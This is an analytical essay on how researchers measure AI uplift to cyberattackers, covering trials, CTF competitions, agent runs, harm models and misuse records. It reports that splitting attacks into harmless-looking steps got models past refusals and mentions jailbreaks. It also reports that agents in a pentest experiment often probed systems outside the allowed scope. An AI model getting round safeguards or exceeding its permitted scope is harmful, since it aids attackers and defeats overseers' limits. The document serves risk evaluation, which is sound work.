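UK AISI commissioned the RAND trial to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a complete attack of several steps. Participants were either novices or more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

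Half of the participants had access to AI chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still had to carry out the attack themselves.

The 18-point gain for novices and the 5-point gain for technical participants were both in completing the easiest chain. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI.

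In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may also be biased despite random assignment, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose two people without AI finish in 2 and 4 hours, an average of 3. With AI, two equally skilled people finish in 1 and 2 hours, but three weaker people who would otherwise have failed also finish, in 7 hours each. The average with AI is 4.8 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it halved the time of everyone who could have finished without it. If something similar happened in the trial, the true gain in speed was larger than the reported one. But few people finished, so the reported gain could also be due to chance.

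Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Onboarding can raise the completion rate even if AI doesn't help with later questions. For example, 50 percent of novices might get past the first question without AI and 80 percent with it. If 40 percent of those who get past it in each group complete the chain, the completion rate is 20 percent without AI and 32 percent with it.

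The trial can't separate skills from motivation, and some of the motivation may come from the experiment itself. Participants know which group they are in, and those who learn they can't use AI may give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues list such expectancy effects among the problems with uplift trials. Drug trials control for them with a placebo, but participants in an uplift trial would soon notice that a chatbot was fake.

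Refusals probably lowered the estimates, since half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. An attacker who knew a reliable jailbreak would lose less time to refusals.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Most of the uplift estimates in the RAND trial were not statistically significant. A result is usually considered significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if AI had no effect. A result can fail this test because AI has little effect or because the trial is too small to detect a larger one.

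A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent convention and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20 to 38 percent, a gain of 18 points. The formula gives 96 people per group, and more exact versions give 98 or 99. The RAND trial had about 78 per group before splitting them by skill. If half of them were novices, it compared about 39 novices with AI to 39 without, and had only about a 42 percent chance of detecting a gain like this one.

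A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly than a verdict of "not significant". With 39 novices per group and success rates of 20 percent without AI and 38 percent with it, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +38 percentage points, so AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the success rate.

Small gains are much harder to detect. A trial would need about 1,560 people per group to detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent. Showing that one type of participant gains more than another is also hard. If the novices' rate rose from 20 to 38 percent and the technical participants' from 50 to 55, with 39 people in each of the four groups, the difference between the two gains would be 13 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points. The RAND trial is therefore very weak evidence that novices gain more than technical people, and Aguirre and colleagues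 call the evidence limited.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.5 percent for new causal claims. At that threshold, detecting a rise from 20 to 38 percent would take about 163 people per group instead of 96. A strict threshold makes sense in most research because it reduces false alarms. But unless the trial is larger, it also makes missing a real danger more likely, which may be worse than a false alarm in a safety test.

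Small trials can still detect large effects. In a penetration-testing experiment reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026), the person with an AI agent outscored the person without one in 18 of 20 matched pairs.

The results on RAND's harder chains, which almost nobody completed, are also more informative than those on the easiest one. If AI had raised the completion rate on a harder chain by 18 points, and everyone with AI had attempted it, about 14 people would have finished. That so few did is good evidence that 2025 chatbots didn't make those attacks easy for people like these within eight hours, although AI may still have helped them get further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators state which effects a small trial could and couldn't have detected.

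### The outcome was still a set of CTF challenges

A trial provides direct evidence on transfer, the step from what a model can do to what a person achieves with it, but its results still have to be extrapolated. RAND's tasks, for example, were themselves CTF challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

The 18-point gain therefore means that more novices solved an exercise designed to be solvable, and success rates against real companies may not rise by the same amount. Real uplift could be smaller, because defenders might catch novices whom AI had helped past the first step. It could also be larger, because a criminal can look for the weakest of thousands of targets and spend weeks on it. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

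### A study of reverse engineers

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied 48 reverse engineers, half self-described novices and half self-described experts. Each participant analyzed two programs of similar difficulty and had AI for one, chosen at random. Talent was equal in the two conditions because the same people worked in both.

The participants used IDA Pro, a program for reading compiled code, and couldn't run the programs they were analyzing. The AI features could summarize code, suggest names for its parts, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o as the default. Participants explained in writing how to get the flag instead of submitting it. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the main outcome was the score divided by the minutes spent.

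With AI, novices understood about 98 percent more per minute, while experts showed no significant gain. Basque and colleagues concluded that AI had brought novices up to the experts' level. But the size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because Basque and colleagues report their average rate without AI as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another. The novices' average rate with AI was 0.07, so the gain would be much smaller if the 0.06 figure is correct.

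With only 24 experts, this study also had limited statistical power and could easily have missed a moderate gain. The claim that novices with AI matched the experts depends on finding no significant difference between two small groups, which doesn't show that they performed equally well.

A plausible reason experts gain less is that they can recognize a standard encryption method without help, which a novice may need, and spend most of their time on the unusual parts of a program, where AI was less useful. With AI, experts got through four functions (sections of a program) that used common algorithms much faster, but they spent much longer on two with custom code.

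AI seemed to help most at the start, as in the RAND trial. Eleven participants asked the AI all their questions about a function the first time they visited that function, and nine of them were among the ten best performers with AI. But participants weren't randomly assigned to ask early, so better analysts may just ask their questions earlier.

The AI could also mislead people. After it suggested a memory flaw that didn't exist, three participants reported the flaw. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

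Like the RAND trial, the reverse-engineering study suggests that novices may gain more from AI, but the two groups of novices were quite different. Its novices had an average of two years' experience and had already used AI for this work, so some might have counted as technical participants in the RAND trial. The studies also measured different outcomes. The reverse-engineering participants could earn most of the points by explaining how a program works, without finding a way to attack it.

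### NeuroGrid and self-selection

NeuroGrid was a 72-hour online CTF competition in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. It calls this a controlled comparison but doesn't describe random assignment.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
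|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Elite teams with AI had the largest advantage in speed but the smallest in the share of challenges solved, so AI appears to help experts most or least depending on the measure. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, compared with 32 for the best AI team.

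Both columns depend on how Hack The Box calculated them. It took the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 5 percent of the time and human teams 1 percent, and the rates on another were 66 and 60 percent, the average ratio would be about 3, even though the AI teams solved only 16 percent more challenges in total. In NeuroGrid, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27 percent of the challenges and human-only teams 16 percent, a ratio of only 1.7.

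The speed figures are medians for teams that solved each challenge, so they exclude failures, as RAND's did. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all solving teams, while Hack The Box says they were 43 percent faster. Both could be true, because a few very slow solves raise an average but hardly affect a median.

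Some of the fall in the solve-rate advantage among top teams may also come from how it was measured. If the best human teams solve 60 percent of the challenges, no AI team can solve more than 1.67 times as many. Hack The Box also grouped teams by their final rank, which partly depends on how many challenges they solved. If it ranked both types of team together, it compared AI teams with human teams with similar results, which would shrink the gap even if AI had helped a great deal.

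The more serious problem is self-selection. Beginners might bring AI because they expect to struggle, while experts might bring it because they have spent months building their own agents. The invented example below shows how self-selection could make AI appear to speed up experts most when it really speeds up ordinary teams most.

| Time per challenge | Ordinary teams | Elite teams |
|---|---|---|
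| Teams that chose not to use AI | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Teams that chose AI, if they had worked without it | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Teams that chose AI, working with it | 3 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Apparent gain in speed | 1.3 times | 3.75 times |
| True gain in speed | 2 times | 1.25 times |

In a real competition, nobody observes the second row, so nobody can calculate the true gain.

Some evidence suggests that strong teams are more likely to bring AI. At a later Hack The Box event, 33 of the 54 teams that registered AI agents finished in the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Help Net Security concludes that the teams that brought AI were those that least needed help. The agents may have helped these teams place that high, but the agents' accounts earned only 4.6 percent of the points at the event.

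Elite teams may still have gained more speed from AI in NeuroGrid. They had agents, while participants in the RAND and reverse-engineering studies had chatbots and similar tools. Directing an agent well may take more skill than asking a chatbot for advice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of players at a live CTF event, found that expertise affected how well people worked with AI. An expert can also quickly notice when an agent is pursuing an approach that won't work.

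A competition could test this with a phased rollout, one of the solutions that Paskov and colleagues list. The organizers would give agents to a randomly chosen half of the teams on the first day and to the rest on the second. They would estimate the uplift by comparing the two halves' results on the first day. To see whether experts or beginners gained more, they would group teams by their results in earlier competitions instead of their final rank in this one.

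## How an agent's own score relates to what a person gains

A trial with people takes months, while an evaluator can run an agent overnight. For some attacks the agent's result might be enough. If a novice can start an agent that breaks into a server by itself, the novice can now break into that server, even if they learn nothing about hacking. On this argument, the agent's own success rate sets a floor under uplift:

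Uplift ≥ s × a − h

Here a is the agent's success rate working alone, h is the novice's success rate without AI, and s is the chance that the novice gets the agent running as the testers did. As an invented example, suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and the novice 5 percent. The uplift is at least 85 points if every novice can get the agent running, and at least 40 if only half can. For a professional who would succeed 90 percent of the time without AI, the lower bound is zero.

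The argument holds only if the novice has access to the agent, can install and direct it, meets no refusals, and attacks a target like the one in the test. The novice must also let the agent work without interfering, because interference can make the result worse.

### RAND's challenges, repeated with an agent

In the RAND trial, almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, so h was close to zero. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved each one in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20 in fees. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

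This result quickly made the trial look out of date. The trial's last sessions were in January 2026, and the follow-up describes what AI could do in April. RAND published the trial in May and the follow-up four weeks later. The trial's evidence that AI didn't make the harder attacks easy was sound for 2025 chatbots, but it probably no longer held for the tools on sale when the trial's report came out.

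In the follow-up, researchers who knew the challenges typed the prompts, so it still isn't a trial with novices. They could leave cyber terms out of a prompt and still know what to ask for, what a finished attack looks like, and when a process has stopped responding. A novice who saw no output might wait for hours on a stalled process or close a working one just before it succeeded. Showing that an agent can solve every challenge also doesn't establish how often it would, which is the figure the formula requires.

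Sperisen and colleagues noticed one model saving time and money by building on progress that another model had made on the same target. An attacker could benefit in the same way from a system that its owner had only partly repaired. In a test, leftover progress can make an attack look faster and cheaper than it would be from scratch, so evaluators need to reset the target between runs.

### Can a novice meet the conditions?

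Anyone could pay to use both models in this case, but access is harder when developers restrict a model. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This supports the floor argument, but these engineers worked at an AI company and used a model that most people couldn't get, and an anecdote doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

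*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that restrictions and refusals won't work in the long term, because people will share open models that have neither. It calls these models "just as good" as the leading closed ones. That goes further than UK AISI's measurements, which put the best open-weight models four or five months behind on its narrower tests. But that lag would only delay a novice's access.

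Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to set up, though a chatbot can help them. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student who used a security agent on five challenges from an Austrian competition. She solved four, but one took her seven hours, partly because the agent couldn't operate a debugging program and she had to do a calculation by hand. People who had tried that challenge in the competition took under two hours on average. She spent ten hours on the fifth without solving it.

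Her models were much weaker than those in RAND's follow-up, so a novice today would probably have an easier time. But unlike most novices, she had worked with computer systems for about six years, and she is one of the study's two authors. The study shows that a newcomer to hacking can direct an agent, but it doesn't measure her uplift because it has no record of how she would have done without AI.

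Refusals can affect novices more than the people who test models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 players at a 24-hour university event, where they could use a chat assistant based on Claude models. Just over half of the players were novices, with little or no experience of using AI for security challenges, but their logs contained 91 percent of the errors caused by safety restrictions. One player asked for a target's social security number and was refused. Agents using the same models on the same challenges didn't run into these problems, so an evaluator who had tested only the agents would have missed them.

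Refusals may matter less when each request looks harmless. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues split cyberattacks into small steps and found that models rarely refused them, even when the same models recognized the safety concern in a separate test. But a novice may not know how to divide an attack into steps.

At the university event, the best agent working alone would have finished second among the human teams, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have finished third. Most teams did worse than either agent, even though their chat assistant also used Sonnet 4.5. The players' most common approach was to paste in a whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it, but it wasn't designed to solve challenges by itself. Some weaker players kept repeating the request, which worked about 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices' tasks in general.

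The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge. Still, it suggests that an agent's score can be a lower bound only for someone who starts an agent, not for everyone with access to the same model. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in biology.

The last condition, a similar target, is the hardest to check. RAND's targets were vulnerable machines that nobody was defending, so the result sets a lower bound for attacks on machines like those. On a harder network, the agent's success rate might be close to zero, and a lower bound near zero would not show how much a person could achieve with its help.

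### When a person gets further than the agent

Yu and colleagues used such a network in the penetration-testing experiment they published in November 2026. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and started with only an entry address and a statement of which systems they were allowed to test. Participants could reach a few public-facing machines directly, but had to break into these to reach the company's internal network.

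Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it a score from 1 point for minor information to 8 points for complete control of a machine. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
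| Best score | 158 | 135 | 76 |

The floor argument fails here for points scored. It predicts a gain of at least 49 points (76 minus 26.75), but people with AI gained only 39 on average. The argument holds for access to the internal network, but it isn't useful because the agent failed to get in, which puts the floor below zero. The share of people who got in rose from 15 percent without AI to 65 percent with it. With 20 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for that gain is wide, roughly 24 to 76 percentage points, but well above zero.

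The agent scored well without getting far because each valid finding earns points, and it found many weaknesses in the one public website it kept working on. A participant who began with the same website told the agent to switch to a different one after progress stalled, and the agent then got into the internal network. Of the 13 people with AI who reached that network, 12 got in through this second website.

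Other participants helped by refusing to give up. When the model reported that it had exhausted the possible attacks, one participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. Participants also interrupted a slow password-guessing attempt and asked the model to investigate when an exploit was taking longer than they expected from experience.

They typically intervened 44 times in the eight hours, or about once every 11 minutes. Those who intervened more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70), but this doesn't show that intervening caused the higher scores, because an attack that is going well also gives a person more decisions to make.

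It isn't clear how much of this help a novice could give. Everyone in the experiment had done practical penetration testing, and 13 of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience. Choosing the more promising website probably takes some of that experience, while telling a model to keep looking takes almost none. An agent's software could send that message automatically, which might make the agent more successful without a person's help and raise the minimum a person could gain from it.

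The single run is the weakest part of the comparison. An agent that could reach the internal network half the time would have a 50 percent chance of failing in one run, so Yu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the agent needed a person. More runs would have been fairly cheap, since each participant's use of the model cost roughly $7.50, about 5 percent of their 1,000-yuan fee.

The university event provides some evidence that human help improves an agent's results. When the best agent's developers gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed, it solved two of them, which would have moved it from second place to first. On one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its computer didn't have. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead. But the developers knew the agent well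 and already knew where it had failed, so ordinary users might not have helped it as much.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the highest score, 158, came from someone without AI. Two people without AI got into the internal network through its gateway, a route that nobody with AI used successfully. The group without AI also made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. The people with AI all used the same model and tended to follow similar paths. The top scorer worked only without AI, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse with it. An average gain across the group is therefore poor evidence of how AI affects the most skilled attackers.

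Because of its rules, the test may also understate how much a criminal could gain from AI. In about a fifth of their interventions, participants set limits on the agent or stopped it, often to keep it away from systems they weren't allowed to test. Even so, 15 of the 20 people with AI made at least one attempt outside what the rules allowed, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. A criminal wouldn't spend time on this supervision, although an agent that probes more machines may be easier to detect.

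### Cheaper substitutes for a trial

Using short tasks that a novice might realistically attempt can reduce the cost of a trial. Che and colleagues designed eight such tasks, had experts check the steps in each, and tested whether ten models could write working code for them. Most produced complete code. They then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, some with model-written code and some with only the internet.

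People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 1.71. A separate analysis, which treated each task as its own small study, was less clear. It estimated a 59 percent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it, but the interval of 46 to 72 percent includes 50 percent, which would mean no difference. The evidence points to a modest gain from mid-2025 models, though the study is too small to show how much the gain varies between tasks.

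Che and colleagues also report that, among people who completed tasks both with and without help, the weaker performers closed 47 percent of the gap to the best. Some of this could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, even without help.

Running only the code tests would cost much less, since they need no participants, but it would only measure whether a model will write useful code for a step that someone has already defined. The human part of the study is needed to measure whether a novice can work out the steps, run the code and fix it when it fails.

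Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing most trials with a forecast. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × B₁ + β₂ × B₂ + … + βₙ × Bₙ

U is uplift, each B is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the earlier trials. The proposal for cyber is to combine coding tests with exploit-writing or penetration-testing scores. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a set limit.

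This could eventually save a lot of time, but cyber researchers have far too few trials to estimate the weights. The trials also have to measure uplift in the same way. Even the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer depends on which outcome is measured. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it is 2.5 for average scores and 4.3 for reaching the internal network. Weights estimated from people using chatbots also might not apply to people using agents.

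Live competitions supply many participants and detailed logs at little extra cost. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied different levels of autonomy in competitions designed around language models and held in several regions. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which draws on data from a live event, reports a widening gap between people's ability to use AI and their ability to understand and supervise it. Such studies can show where people get stuck, but they can't give a fair estimate of uplift when players choose their own tools.

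For attacks that an agent already completes alone, a trial of an hour or two per person, instead of eight, might be enough. Researchers could give novices an ordinary computer and a written goal, then count how many can install an agent, start it and recognize when it has finished. This would estimate s, the main figure missing from RAND's follow-up. If 30 of 40 novices succeeded, the 95 percent interval would run from about 60 to 86 percent, which is precise enough to show whether installation is still a serious barrier.

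## From measured ability to attacks in the world

Even if evaluators knew exactly how much an AI model improved a person's chance of breaking into a system, they wouldn't know how much harm would follow. Harm also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and what they do once they get in. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) raises this objection to most cyber testing. Risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Evaluators identify a hazard when they choose an ability to test. The score is some evidence about frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but not about consequences.

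Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests that an attacker might send to a chatbot, phrased as ordinary technical questions. Three leading models of 2024 agreed to help with at least 90 percent of them and answered between 33 and 55 percent correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate because the chatbots sped up known techniques but didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks or let anyone attack on a much larger scale. That rating was reasonable for chatbots, but agents have since weakened both assumptions.

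One reply to the objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testing many of them makes sense as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but point out that researchers with limited time must still choose which dangers to work on.

### Expected harm and bottlenecks

A simple formula shows what a capability score leaves out:

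Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

Uplift, as defined earlier, concerns only P(success). Because the stages of an attack can limit one another, doubling an attacker's success at one stage often does not double the harm, even though the formula suggests it would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 gangs each send 10,000 phishing emails a month, and 2 percent of recipients give away their bank passwords. Each gang gets 200 passwords, but it has enough bank accounts to receive stolen money from only 10 thefts a month. At $3,000 per theft, the gangs steal $1.5 million a month in total. If AI doubles the share of recipients who give away their passwords, each gang gets 400 passwords but can still carry out only 10 thefts. With more victims to choose from, it might raise the average theft to $3,300, which would increase the total harm by 10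 percent, to $1.65 million. If AI had instead helped the gangs open twice as many accounts, the harm would have doubled.

Some stages also leave little room for improvement. If attackers already succeed at a stage 90 percent of the time, perfecting it raises their overall success rate by at most 11 percent. A stage where they succeed 5 percent of the time could in principle improve twentyfold.

Real phishing may work somewhat like the invented example. Language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that criminals may just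 have been slow to adopt AI. The figures measure attacks, not losses, so they wouldn't show if criminals used better emails to steal more money with the same number of attacks.

Researchers may even have tested the wrong skill. Some scammers are thought to write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails might be less useful to these scammers.

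### What each stage of an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find the bottlenecks before testing a model. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on real incidents. They then chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown vulnerabilities, favoring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

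Ten security experts at Google then estimated what each stage of 13 famous attacks would cost to repeat without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
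| Achieving the final goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Communicating with infected machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36 percent less, while free installation would save only 3 percent. These estimates give some support to WMDP-Cyber's emphasis on weaponization but suggest that the quiz needs far more questions on reconnaissance.

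The 13 attacks include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, so the shares may be quite different for ordinary crime. The experts also assumed that a typical Google security specialist, paid $500,000 a year, would do the work. A stage that takes this specialist two weeks may be impossible for a novice at any price, and AI that makes it possible for the novice would do more than save money.

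Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges related to the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40 percent of tasks about avoiding detection and similar skills, but about 6 percent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. By late 2026 the order seemed to have reversed. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's short exploitation tasks and about half of those on evasion. The two sets of tasks differed, but it would be risky to plan defenses around the stages where an older model did best.

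The framework is meant to estimate how much a model cuts the cost of each stage of an attack. The experiment measured solve rates, and turning those into savings still takes judgement, because a model that solves 40 percent of evasion tasks doesn't necessarily make evasion 40 percent cheaper.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Murray and colleagues tried to make the whole calculation from a benchmark score to dollars of damage per year. Their nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state.

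For each scenario, they first estimated the harm without AI, using threat reports, past cases and an expert's review. They split P(success) into stages from MITRE ATT&CK and multiplied the stages' probabilities. To account for AI, they looked at about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because they considered multiple-choice questions unrealistic. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs.

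The link between score and harm comes from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. In effect, the researchers asked each expert to imagine an AI that can solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones, and to estimate how often a gang using it would succeed at a given stage of an attack. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They did the same for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. One scenario required about 50 such sets of estimates from each expert.

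Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for total harm.

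With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor in the harm formula explained most of the increase. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

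All of this relies heavily on judgement because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no verifiable data connect benchmark scores with uplift. In the ransomware scenario, the result depended heavily on whether the experts were human or simulated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the formula multiplies the estimates together, these differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

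The phishing result looks especially weak. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, so the estimate depends on a guess about how well a model that solves hacking puzzles would do at phishing. The calculations also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Cybench has since saturated, so its scores can no longer show further increases in risk.

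Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is harder when everyone describes a risk as "moderate" or "severe".

They calculate the results with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each one's probability depends on the quantities that lead into it. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool for setting risk thresholds, because it can combine different types of evidence and update the estimate as more arrives. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model can write working exploits, and that an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time if the model can and 2 percent if it can't. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 4.4 percent. If a new test raises the 30 percent to 80, the overall chance becomes 8.4 percent. The network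 keeps these calculations consistent, but someone still has to supply the two attack success rates.

### Records of misuse

Data on real attackers could replace some of these guesses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact.

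Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the risk score, it had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of attack techniques a person used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The highest-scoring attacker, who ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. This attacker stood out for using software that let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

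This finding is a problem for anyone who judges danger mainly by the attacker's skill. But the correlation may be weak partly because of how the score works. A beginner who relies on the model for everything could score highly on the model's contribution, which would offset their low skill. The score also doesn't measure harm. Guru and colleagues say it measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

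Most of the attackers used AI for preparation. About two-thirds used it to develop malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives such activities a lot of weight.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were moving towards more dangerous work, but say better detection may have contributed. Investigators can count only the cases they notice, which causes detection bias. The invented example below assumes 1,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, 500 of them low risk and 500 medium risk or higher.

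| | Low-risk accounts caught | Medium- or higher-risk accounts caught | Share at medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 33% |
| Second half | 200 of 500 | 255 of 500 | 56% |

The attackers haven't changed. The company has only become better at catching the more dangerous ones, and its records show the same rise that Anthropic reported.

Guru and colleagues have some other evidence of a real change. From the first half of the year to the second, attackers' use of AI to develop tools fell by 12 percent, while their use of it to look for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent. But the same pattern could also appear if the company had become better at detecting activity inside networks.

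The selection of accounts adds to the uncertainty. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may favor long and elaborate operations. They couldn't see anyone using an open-weight model on a private computer. Google's 12,000 records are similarly limited to attempts that somebody noticed.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities and the curl case

Another possible criterion is the number of serious software vulnerabilities that organizations disclose. Epoch AI counted these disclosures at 21 notable organizations around the time Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Disclosures of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

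The 262 percent rise in disclosures could be due to a better model or to more searching, because Anthropic's program came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If an older model would have found as many flaws per dollar, and partners spent about 3.6 times as much on searching, disclosures would have risen by the same amount. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

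Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that earlier tools were already good. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

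Mythos Preview may still have been better at finding flaws, because if few were left to find, even a much better model would have had little to report. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very capable, but that its advantage over earlier models may have come more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

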